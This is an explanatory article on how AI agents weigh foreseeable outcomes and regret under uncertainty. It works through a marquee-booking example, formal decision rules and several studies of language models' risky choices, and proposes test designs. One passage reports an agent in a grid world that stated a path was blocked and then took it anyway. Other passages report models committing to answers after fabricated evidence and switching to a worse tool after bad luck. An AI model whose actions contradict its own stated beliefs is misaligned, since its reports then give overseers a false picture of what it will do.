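# How AI agents weigh foreseeable outcomes under uncertainty, and how to test it

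## What it means to weigh a foreseeable outcome

AI agents that change software, answer customers or spend money on other people's behalf have to choose between actions without being sure what each will lead to. An agent weighs a foreseeable outcome when it predicts, before choosing, what an option may lead to and how likely that is, and takes that prediction into account. An agent's results are a poor guide to whether it does this, because they also depend on luck, so a tester has to examine how the agent chooses.

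### Agents, and why they do not repeat themselves

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, sees their results and continues. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the loop that makes such a model an agent. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. Software called a harness turns the model's text into actions, such as a search or a payment, and the results back into text.

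Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without implying human-like understanding. "Predict", "weigh" and "regret" should be read the same way when they describe a machine.

Most of what follows uses one example, in which a host asks an agent to arrange an outdoor lunch. The agent can read the forecast, which gives a 10% chance of rain, and can book a marquee for £120. If it rains and there is no marquee, the host will have to rent a hall at the last minute for £400.

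An agent given this task twice, in identical words, may book the marquee one time and not the other, because its output is sampled. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. An early difference in wording can lead to a different line of reasoning, and from there to a different action. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this effect in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages.

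Developers can set a model's randomness, or "temperature", to zero so that it always picks the most probable token, but its answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers vary because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which token is most probable.

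For a tester, this means an agent's tendency is a rate, and one run is a single sample. An agent that makes the wrong choice about the marquee 30% of the time will still get three runs in a row right about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Its chance of getting twenty in a row right is less than one in a thousand.

### Risk, uncertainty and a small sum

Decision theorists call a choice a "decision under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, and a "decision under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that almost every real decision falls under uncertainty by this standard. Only textbook dice and coins have probabilities known for certain, so treating any other problem as one of risk is a deliberate simplification.

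Test designers often simplify the task by stating probabilities in the prompt, which makes the agent's predictions easier to score. If the prompt gives a 10% chance of rain, the tester can compare the agent's prediction with a reference probability, meaning the one that follows from the information the agent received. Giving the agent three days of pressure readings instead is closer to real work, but the tester may no longer know the right answer.

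With probabilities in hand, the standard way to compare options is expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up. For the lunch without a marquee, the expected cost is

0.10 × £400 + 0.90 × £0 = £40.

The marquee costs £120 whatever the weather. The orthodox rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sums up as preferring the option with the greatest expected value, therefore favours doing without it. The two options are equally good when the chance of rain is 30%, since 0.30 × £400 is £120. Other rules are defensible too. A host who could not find £400 at short notice might sensibly pay for the marquee at a 10% chance of rain.

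### Before the outcome and after it

The agent does the sum, books no marquee, and it rains. The host is £400 worse off and annoyed.

The decision was sound ex ante, given the information the agent had before the outcome, although ex post, with the outcome known, it cost £280 more than the alternative would have. Only the ex ante judgment bears on whether the agent chose well. Baron and Hershey (1988) state in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. People find this principle hard to apply. Students in that study were told of a bypass operation with an 8% risk of death, and they rated the decision to operate lower when the patient died than when the patient lived, although the risk was the same.

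Outcomes sometimes carry information, and Baron and Hershey are careful about when. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns something about the deck, but someone who knows it is an ordinary deck and puts each card back learns nothing. Rain at lunch on one day after a 10% forecast is no reason to distrust the forecaster. Rain on five days out of five would be, because a sound 10% forecast would produce that run about once in 100,000 times. An outcome can also mislead a judge who does not know what the decider knew and guesses it from the result. This problem is easier to avoid with agents than with people, because a tester can record all the text the agent had in front of it and give a judge exactly that.

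An outcome is foreseeable if a competent forecaster with the agent's information could have given it a useful probability before the choice. Foreseeable does not mean likely. Rain at 10% was foreseeable, and had the hall cost £2,000 the same 10% would have justified the marquee. Nor does it mean foreseen. An agent that never opens the forecast has not foreseen the rain, though the rain was there to be foreseen. (Does a forecast one click away count as "the agent's information"? Testers should settle that before they run anything, because it decides whether not looking is a failure.)

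Some outcomes only look foreseeable afterwards. Say a water main bursts and floods the lawn. Nobody could have usefully estimated the chance of that beforehand, yet by evening a neighbour will remember a damp patch by the gate and wonder why no one took notice. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1975 that people who knew how a story ended overestimated the probability that others, who did not know, would have given to that ending. Later attempts to reproduce the result have been mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021, whose first study had 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Whatever the size of the effect in people, a tester can easily guard against it by writing down what was foreseeable before anyone sees a result.

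### Three things called regret

"Regret" has three meanings in the literature on choice, and articles about AI agents slide between them.

In ordinary speech, regret is a feeling. Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, defines it as the negative emotion people have when they realise or imagine that they would be better off had they acted differently. Experienced regret follows a choice that has gone wrong, while anticipated regret comes before a choice and can change it. Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016), in *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making*, followed 108 people for eight days and found that they regretted 30% of the decisions they had made and expected to regret 70% of those they had yet to make.

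For an AI agent, anticipated and experienced regret have to be defined by what a tester can observe. Anticipated regret is a change in the agent's present choice caused by the prospect of learning later that another option would have done better. Experienced regret is a measurable change in the agent's words or behaviour after a choice has proved worse than the alternative. Language models learn from human writing, so they can easily produce an apology. None of these tests measures whether any feeling accompanies the words.

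Theories of choice also treat regret as a quantity, the gap between what an option yields and what the best alternative would have yielded, and give it some weight in the decision. Minimax regret, a rule from the 1950s, picks the option whose largest possible gap is smallest. At the lunch, going without the marquee risks a gap of £280 and booking it risks one of £120, so minimax regret selects booking, whereas expected value favours going without. Regret theory, which economists developed in 1982, also takes probabilities into account.

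A regret term of this kind can describe choices even if the chooser feels nothing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) includes one among the formulas it uses to model language models' choices between gambles, where it summarizes a pattern. In *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions*, Charalambous (2025) programs one into simulated people who decide whether to get vaccinated.

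In machine learning, regret measures the payoff an agent loses compared with the best available choice or policy. I'll call this performance regret to distinguish it from the other two kinds. *TextBandit* (2025) adds it up over repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses it to show how much models lose by answering when the penalty for a wrong answer makes not answering the better policy. The amount of regret depends on the benchmark. The agent that skipped the marquee on the wet day has a performance regret of £280 compared with the best choice in hindsight, but none compared with the best policy available beforehand.

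A low score on this measure means that the agent's choices lost little payoff. It doesn't show whether the agent feels regret or whether the prospect of regret influenced its choices. The tester computes the score from the choices and the payoffs, so any process that makes the right choices will score well, including a one-line program that books a marquee whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30%. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how models combine evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had a decision regret of 0.0004 or less throughout one set of conditions, while GPT-6 Luna's was between 0.06 and 0.13. These results don't show which of the three was more inclined to avoid regret.

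A strong tendency to avoid regret can even raise an agent's performance regret. Zeelenberg describes an experiment in which shoppers who first considered how they would feel after a wrong decision leaned towards an expensive, well-known brand over a cheaper, riskier one that might be better. Similarly, an agent that books the marquee at 10% to avoid reproach loses £80 per lunch on average, the difference between £120 and £40.

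### Four questions to put to an agent

Testing how an agent weighs foreseeable outcomes comes down to four questions, in this order:

1. Does the agent predict the consequences of its options? Before it decides about the marquee, can it state that rain is possible, how likely it is, and that rain would mean paying for a hall?
2. Do its predictions guide its choice? If the forecast rises from 10% to 60%, does the booking change?
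3. Does the prospect of regret change the choice? Does the agent choose differently when it expects to find out what the other option would have yielded?
4. How does a known outcome change the next decision? After one wet lunch, does it book a marquee for every lunch, whatever the forecast?

The result of one of these tests doesn't establish the results of the others. For instance, an agent can make a plan that reaches its goal without foreseeing the plan's other consequences. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives the example of a household robot that plans to open a window to clear smoke but fails to anticipate that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill.

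The evidence is most divided on whether a model's decisions follow its predictions. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions on cases from kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the power to predict the model's decisions that all its other answers had together. In weak models, stated probabilities predicted decisions much less well. These results support taking a capable model's stated probabilities seriously. But *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested models on questions that nobody could have answered from the material. Adding fabricated evidence raised the share of cases in which models committed to an answer by 48 percentage points, while their stated probability moved away from 50% by only about 3 points. A tester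 who checked only the probabilities would have missed the change in behavior. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three cases of the same split, in which a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a path was blocked and took it anyway.

An agent can also act consistently on a wrong prediction. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, the models' stated beliefs were on average farther from the correct ones than those of a dummy player that never revised its beliefs. Yet where the Qwen and Mistral models responded to the state of the game, their actions followed their stated beliefs. An agent that misreads a 10% chance as 40% and then books the marquee makes the same mistake, because its choice fits a wrong prediction. Asking for the prediction on its own may not be enough to catch this,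 because the prediction can change once payoffs are introduced. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) therefore uses two error measures, one for a belief that changes when payoffs are introduced and another for a decision that contradicts the belief stated alongside it.

A tester also cannot infer anticipated regret from a cautious choice. An agent that books when the chance of rain is 10% may have misjudged that chance, or may give large losses extra weight whether or not it will compare them with the outcome of another choice. To isolate regret, the tester needs two versions of a task that differ only in whether the agent will learn what the rejected option would have yielded. The lunch example cannot provide this, since everyone can see whether it rained.

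An agent that makes good choices now may still make bad ones after bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had eleven models write a lesson from a past run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson and the full record of both tools, and named the tool to use next. It named the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson and the record showed the same failure. Some of those switches are defensible, because half of the records did not rule out that the failure signalled a lasting fault. But only the note differed between the two conditions, and the evidence about the tools was the same.

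## Choosing the decision rule to judge the agent against

Suppose the forecast gives a 25% chance of rain and the agent books the marquee. Going without one would cost the host £100 on average, against £120 for the marquee, so a tester who scores by expected value counts the booking as an error. Under minimax regret, the booking is correct whatever the chance of rain. Because the score depends on the rule, a tester who picks the rule after seeing the answers can make almost any agent look sensible.

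Most work on risky choice uses one of four rules: expected utility, minimax regret, regret theory or prospect theory. These rules usually give the same answer when one option has a better outcome whatever happens, so the informative test items are those where their answers differ.

### Expected utility and minimax regret

Expected utility replaces each payoff x with a number u(x), its worth to the chooser, and weights that number by the payoff's probability p:

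U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Under expected utility theory, the chooser takes the option with the larger U, the probability-weighted average of the utility u(x) of each possible payoff x. If u(x) = x, this is expected value. If u flattens as payoffs grow, the chooser is averse to risk. For example, an 80% chance of £5,000 has a higher expected value (£4,000) than a certain £3,500, but with u(x) = √x the gamble scores 56.6 and the certain sum scores 59.2. Choosing the £3,500 is therefore consistent with expected utility theory, so a tester who wants to call that choice wrong has to say which u the agent should have used.

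The rule depends on a few conditions, two of which matter below. Completeness requires a chooser to be able to rank any two options or judge them equally good. Transitivity requires someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does without probabilities. It measures regret separately in each state of the world:

regret of an option in a state = best payoff in that state − the option's payoff in that state

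The chooser then takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the following case the two rules disagree.

| | Good state (30%) | Bad state (70%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Option B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Expected value favours B. Minimax regret favours A, because choosing B could mean missing out on 60, while choosing A could mean missing out on only 40. It would still favour A if the good state had a 1% chance, which would make A's expected value 1. Minimax regret is therefore a reasonable standard when nobody can supply probabilities, but a bad one for an agent that is supposed to read the forecast, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

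Minimax regret also depends on which other options are available. If we add an option C that pays 0 in the good state and 90 in the bad one, A's largest regret rises to 90, B's stays at 60 and C's is 100. The rule now picks B instead of A, even though C itself ranks last. A tester who scores by minimax regret therefore has to fix the full list of options the agent could have taken, which is easy in a quiz but hard when the agent is doing office work.

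### Regret theory and prospect theory

Neither rule describes people well. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) discusses the best-known counterexample to expected utility. Most people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. With u(0) = 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1m) is larger than 0.10 × u($5m), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function u fits both.

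Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982 and David Bell developed independently that year, explains such choices by what the chooser gave up. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* attributes the problem to treating money as a complete description of an outcome. A person who learns that another option would have paid more suffers a loss beyond the money itself, and may give up some money to avoid it.

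Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, sets out the standard version. Someone who takes x and passes up y gets u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)), where R is zero when the two are equal, positive when x is better (rejoicing) and negative when it is worse (regret). Comparing the two possible choices state by state gives one function of the difference between them, Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d). The chooser prefers f to g when

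p₁Q(u(f₁) − u(g₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(fₙ) − u(gₙ)) > 0

where f₁ and g₁ are what the two options pay in the same state. A convenient form for worked examples is

Q(d) = d + k·sgn(d)·|d|^a

in which sgn(d) is 1 for a positive difference, −1 for a negative one and 0 for none, k sets how much regret counts and a sets how fast it grows with the size of the miss. Let u(x) = x. If k = 0, then Q(d) = d, and the sum is the expected value of f minus the expected value of g. If a = 1, then Q(d) = (1 + k)d, which multiplies that difference by a constant and changes no choice. Any linear Q therefore gives back expected value (or expected utility, if u is curved).

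When Q is linear (a = 1), regret theory makes the same choices as expected value. It can differ only when Q is curved. In the table above, A beats B by 60 in the good state and loses to it by 40 in the bad one. With payoffs in tens, k = 1 and a = 2, Q(6) is 42 and Q(4) is 20, so the sum for A over B is 0.3 × 42 − 0.7 × 20 = −1.4, and B narrowly wins. If a is 3, the sum is 0.3 × 222 − 0.7 × 68 = 19, and A wins. As a grows, the largest gap outweighs the others whatever its probability, so in a choice between two options regret theory approaches minimax regret.

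In the lunch example, with a = 2, k = 1 and costs in hundreds of pounds, a regret-averse host books the marquee once the chance of rain passes about 20%, while a host who maximises expected value waits for 30%. When the chance is between those figures, the regret-averse host pays more on average to avoid regret. A curved u, or too much weight on small risks, would produce the same early booking.

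Overweighting small probabilities is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose. It makes two changes to expected utility. The chooser values gains and losses from a reference point instead of total wealth, and replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). In the common version that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* sets out, a gain x is worth x^σ, a loss of x is worth −λx^σ, and

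w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A gamble that can either win or lose has the value w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y), where v is the worth just defined. A σ below 1 makes each further pound count for less, a λ above 1 makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain, and a γ below 1 gives small probabilities extra weight. With γ = 0.61, a 10% chance counts as about 19%.

Changing the reference point can reverse a choice even when the final amounts stay the same. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, reuse a pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, people receive 1,000 and choose between 500 more for certain and a 50% chance of 1,000 more. In the second, they receive 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In both, people choose between ending up with 1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with 1,000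 or 2,000. Most people choose the certain option in the first question and the gamble in the second.

Some tasks can't reveal every parameter. At the lunch, both options cost money, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. The agent would make the same choice about the marquee whether it was extremely averse to losses or not averse at all. A tester who wants to measure loss aversion needs choices that mix gains and losses.

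### A cycle among three identical gambles

Regret theory differs most sharply from its rivals in a choice between options that the rival theories rank equally. Three states are equally likely, and the three options have the following payoffs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Option C | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Every option gives a one-in-three chance each of 10, 20 and 30. Expected utility and prospect theory depend only on the amounts and their probabilities, so under either rule the three are equally good. Now take k = 1, a = 2 and payoffs in tens, so that Q(1) = 2 and Q(2) = 6. Against A, option B is behind by 1 in two states and ahead by 2 in the third, which gives

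(−2 − 2 + 6) / 3 = 0.67

and B beats A. Against B, option C is behind by 1, ahead by 2 and behind by 1, so C beats B by the same margin. Against C, option A is ahead by 2 and behind by 1 twice, so A beats C. The preferences run in a circle. They do so for any positive k and any a above 1, because one gap of 2 then outweighs two gaps of 1. Minimax regret applied to two options at a time produces the same circle.

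### The dispute over whether weighing regret is rational

A chooser with circular preferences can lose money and gain nothing. Someone who holds A would pay £1 to exchange it for B, because the fee changes the differences to −1.1, −1.1 and +1.9, and the sum of the Q values is still positive (5.51 − 2.31 − 2.31 = 0.89). The same person would pay £1 to exchange B for C and another £1 to exchange C for A, and would then hold the original option with £3 less. People who make such exchanges once or twice in a lifetime may never lose money this way, but software that can accept a thousand offers an hour is more exposed.

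The same arithmetic reveals a second problem. If A pays £1 more in every state, so that it pays £31, £21 or £11, it is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more, which economists call stochastic dominance. Yet the regret sum still favours B. *Similarity Judgments in Choice under Uncertainty* (1998) calls the theory's predictions on this point controversial because they present violations of dominance as rational.

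Defenders reply that the objection leaves regret out of the outcomes. If Bell is right, getting 20 after turning down 30 is worse than getting 20 after turning down 10, so a person who treats the two differently is judging them accurately. This is a fair defence for people, but it depends on the regret being real, and nobody has shown that a language model feels regret. An agent acting for somebody else can use the defence only if that person would feel the regret or has asked the agent to help them avoid it. If the host would badly regret a wet lunch, booking at 25% serves the host well.

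Another defence of regret theory openly gives up transitivity. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) derives a form of the theory from conditions close to those Savage used for expected utility, but drops transitivity and strengthens some of the others. For choices among more than two options, the preference between any two depends on what else is available, so the £1 trades work only on someone who compares two options at a time and forgets the third.

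Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, give a reason to minimise regret that does not depend on feelings. In their model, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome that occurs if the agent could have prevented it, given what everyone else did. Their example is a cleaning robot in a shopping centre whose work a customer may help or hinder. They prove that the robot minimises the responsibility it can expect to bear if it chooses a regret-minimising strategy that no other strategy dominates. An agent that has to answer for what it allowed might reasonably choose this way. But the model has no probabilities, so like minimax regret it treats a remote possibility the same as a likely one.

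*Transitive regret* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2011) shows that, over shared states, any regret-based preference that is complete, transitive and continuous and favours higher payoffs must be expected utility. This holds for almost any way of combining the regrets from the separate states, not just the simple sum used above. The three options show why. Comparing B with A, C with B and A with C gives the same list of regrets each time, so a regret-based chooser who strictly prefers B to A must also prefer C to B and A to C, which is a circle. A transitive regret-based chooser must therefore rate all three as equal.

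Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found a flaw in the first step of the proof. As printed, Proposition 1 said that transitivity and continuity alone force a regret-based chooser to be indifferent between options with the same distribution. Chang and Liu describe a chooser who never ranks any option as at least as good as any other. This chooser trivially meets the printed conditions but is not indifferent between any two options. Their second example is a chooser who ranks each option as at least as good as itself and makes no other comparisons. Both examples violate completeness, the condition that a chooser can rank any two options. Bikhchandani and Segal, in *Errata*, accepted that the proposition is false without completeness and restated it with the conditions of the main theorem, which they had meant to apply throughout. The counterexamples do not affect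 the main theorem.

The theorem covers options whose payoffs depend on the same states, not separate gambles such as a spin of a roulette wheel and a throw of dice. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, point out that a losing roulette player would hardly compare the loss with each particular throw in a dice game they never watched. If the player regrets not having played dice at all, and so compares the loss with the whole gamble, transitive preferences other than expected utility become possible. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan kept the outcome-by-outcome comparison for separate gambles and found that only one family of regret functions avoids circular preferences. In that family, Q has the shape of a hyperbolic sine, a curve that steepens on both sides of zero.

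People's circular choices in the laboratory may also not carry over to larger decisions, such as those about investment or insurance. *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021) presents a model in which a chooser has circular preferences among options that are close together but not among options that are far apart.

Given this dispute, expected utility with a stated utility function u is the safest standard for marking an answer wrong. Regret theory is better used as a possible explanation of why an agent deviates from that standard. An agent whose choices fit regret theory has made a mistake only if the person it acts for did not want regret to count.

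### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, is the fullest comparison of these rules on language models. The study gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were either commercial systems from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, or DeepSeek models. Another seven were smaller models with downloadable weights. The other six were snapshots of one open family, OLMo 3, saved partway through its training, so the sample has fewer than 20 independent cases.

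Everything rests on three pairs of gambles. In each, the alternative to the stated payoff is nothing.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The researchers posed every pair of gambles both as gains and as losses. They described the gambles either in words or as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs, and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a short mathematical explanation. They also reversed the order of the options, which made 324 questions per model, and each model answered each question ten times. They compared the models' choices with those of a chooser who always takes the higher expected value, whom the paper calls "economicus".

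Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, agreed closely with the expected-value chooser. Across all the questions, the choice rates of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation with it of between 0.86 and 1, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Conversational models also changed their answers depending on the order of the options and whether they were framed as gains or losses, so any audit has to control for both.

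No model chose much like a person. The highest correlation with the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell into the conversational group. The human correlation with expected value is low partly because the pairs resemble classic problems on which people are known to depart from it. The correlations also ignore how much money each choice gives up. Choosing B gives up about 1% of the expected payoff in pair 1 and an eighth in pair 2, but the two count equally against a model.

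When commercial models saw a history of payoffs instead of stated probabilities, all of their choices moved away from expected value, slightly for the reasoning models and a great deal for the conversational ones. People's choices moved towards it. An agent at work sees a record of past outcomes more often than a stated probability, so a tester who uses only stated probabilities may overrate a conversational model.

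Among the open models, versions of the same model with and without training in mathematical reasoning fell into different groups, and the version with that training came closer to expected value. Later stages of training, including training on human preferences, had no systematic effect. The researchers suggest that the split arises in the first stage after pretraining, when a model learns from worked examples, though they did not vary that stage on its own.

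### Can separate gambles test regret theory?

The study also fitted formulas to the choices. On gambles described in words, the predictions of a four-parameter version of prospect theory correlated at 0.96 or more with the choices of the three commercial reasoning models, at 0.79 with those of people and at 0.55 to 0.87 with those of the commercial conversational models. The regret formula, a version of the Q above with an added parameter for how decisively the chooser acts, did worse, with correlations of 0.61 for GPT-5.1, −0.26 for GPT-4.1 and −0.24 for people.

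The fitted values also look suspect. The decisiveness parameter was at the lowest value the procedure allowed in all eight fits. The exponent a was 538 for GPT-4.1 and 0 for five other models, which means the size of a miss made no difference for those five.

The regret formula's poor fit must come from how it was applied. Regret theory reduces to expected value when k = 0, and the reasoning models mostly chose by expected value, so the formula could not have fit their choices badly if applied correctly. The poor fit therefore doesn't show that language models ignore regret.

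The most likely cause is how the fit matched outcomes. The paper's formula adds up regrets over "the corresponding outcome pairs" of the two gambles, but these gambles have no corresponding outcomes. Pair 3 doesn't specify whether the 10% in which A pays 7 overlaps with the 20% in which B pays 4. If the fit matched outcomes in the order they are listed, it always compared A's 7 with B's 4, and A's zero with B's zero. A then never does worse than B, so no parameter values can make the formula favour B, which has the higher expected value. With the parameter values published for GPT-5.1, this version's predictions have a correlation of 0.64 and a mean squared error of 0.15 when compared with a perfect expected-value chooser. The paper reports 0.61 and 0.15. The similar figures don't prove that the fit matched outcomes this way, but this explanation is more probable than the result being a finding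 about regret.

The missing information matters, because regret theory can recommend opposite choices between the same two gambles. Take pair 1 and let a ball numbered from 1 to 100 decide both payoffs. Suppose A pays 100 on balls 1 to 33 and B pays 96 on balls 1 to 34. With k = 1, a = 2 and payoffs in tens, the sum for A over B is

0.33 × Q(0.4) − 0.01 × Q(9.6) = 0.18 − 1.02 = −0.83 (after rounding)

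and B wins, because of the regret A would bring on ball 34. Now let B pay on balls 34 to 67 instead. The sum becomes

0.33 × Q(10) − 0.34 × Q(9.6) = 36.30 − 34.60 = 1.70

and A wins. The chances and the payoffs are the same in both versions, so under expected utility or prospect theory the choice should be the same too.

Gambles without shared states can therefore test regret theory only together with an assumption about how their outcomes line up, and a bad fit may come from either the theory or the assumption. The ball version removes the assumption. If an agent's choice rate moves from B towards A when only the numbering changes, over enough runs to rule out chance, neither rival rule explains the shift. The three options with identical distributions serve the same purpose. Telling the agent that it will learn the result of the rejected option is a separate manipulation and needs its own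 test. Loomes and Sugden (1987) similarly complained that, in research on people, much of the evidence against expected utility came from experiments designed with the conventional theory in mind, which did not test regret theory directly, so they ran their own experiment to test it.

### Do more advanced models choose more like people?

Bini and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about how models are changing. They asked 12 models from 2023 and 2024 sixteen questions from the psychology literature, 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as judging a probability from evidence. The more advanced models answered the belief questions more rationally but the preference questions more like people do. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like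 answers to one of the six preference questions, the later Claude 3 Opus to four, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five.

Both results can be true, because "more advanced" means different things in them. Bini and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and large models with small ones, but included no model trained for long reasoning, as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were. They conjecture that models grew more human-like through training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. If so, later training on mathematics may have made one group of models less human-like again. Neither study includes a model released in 2026, so a tester with a current agent should treat both results as hypotheses.

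Memorization may also contribute. Bini and colleagues used the original questions, which textbooks have reprinted for decades along with the usual human answers, and larger models are more likely to have memorized them. The literature presents the correct answer to a belief question as correct, and the majority's answer to a preference question as what people do, so recall alone could produce both of their trends. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik wrote new gambles in the classic style to reduce that risk.

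The same choice is also marked differently in the two studies. In the question with 1,000 or 2,000 in hand, Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model chooses the safe option both times, which assumes aversion to risk. Under the other study's expected-value standard, the two options are equal and any answer is acceptable. In pair 2, taking the certain 3,500 counts against a model in one study but would be acceptable under the other's standard.

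"Human-like" is a loose standard too. Bini and colleagues define it by the most common answer in the original experiments, but the size of that majority varies. Liu gave Kahneman and Tversky's problems to 109 students at Guangxi University in China. In the original experiment, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. Among Liu's students, 56% did, which is still a majority, but a small enough one that it is hard to call an agent unlike a person for choosing the gamble.

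A tester can avoid some of this by writing the rule into the prompt, but then learns only whether the agent can follow a rule, not which one it follows unprompted. Stating the rule also doesn't reliably make models follow it. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of rational answers to the preference questions rose by 4.3%. On the three questions about prospect theory, adding a four-step calculation procedure did not help further. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and telling models to avoid the mistakes it described cut rational answers by about 29%.

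## Testing whether anticipated regret changes the choice

A cautious choice alone doesn't show that an agent anticipated regret, so the basic test compares two versions of a task. They have the same amounts and odds and differ only in whether the agent will find out what the rejected option yielded.

### Same payoffs, different feedback

Suppose the agent chooses between a guaranteed 50 and an even chance of 100 or 0. In one condition, the tester truthfully tells the agent that it will see only the result of the option it chooses. If it takes the 50, it never learns how the gamble would have turned out. In the other condition, the tester plays the gamble whatever the agent chooses, and tells the agent in advance that it will see the result.

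For a worked case, count payoffs in tens and let regret subtract 0.04·d² from an option's worth, where d is how much more the other option turned out to pay. Results that the chooser never sees cause no regret. The gamble then carries the same risk of regret in both conditions, because the agent always knows that the safe option pays 50:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.04 × 5²) = 4.5

The safe option is worth its full 5 if the gamble's result stays hidden. If the agent will see that result, half the time it will learn that it missed an extra 50:

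5 − 0.5 × (0.04 × 5²) = 4.5

| The agent will see | Certain 50 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result of its choice | 5 | 4.5 |
| Both results | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A regret-averse agent therefore prefers the certain 50 in the first condition and is indifferent in the second, where it expects to see both results. Over many runs, it should take the gamble more often in the second condition. An agent that doesn't anticipate regret should choose the same way in both conditions, whatever its attitude to risk and however it weights probabilities, so the tester doesn't need to know either.

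Raising the prize slightly changes the prediction from indifference to a reversal, which is easier to test. With a prize of 105 instead of 100, the certain 50 scores 5 and the gamble 4.75 if the agent won't see the gamble's result after declining it. If the agent will see the result, the certain 50 drops to 4.40 and the gamble wins. Any prize between 100 and 110 produces this reversal under this penalty. An agent that chooses by expected value switches to the gamble at 100 in both conditions. A regret-averse agent also switches at 100 when it will see both results, but only at 110 when it won't. A test that always gives full feedback therefore couldn't distinguish the two agents.

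Regret that grows in proportion to the amount missed never changes a choice between two options if the chooser sees both results, as the linear Q in the previous section showed. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026), a theoretical paper, shows that such regret can change the choice when some results stay hidden.

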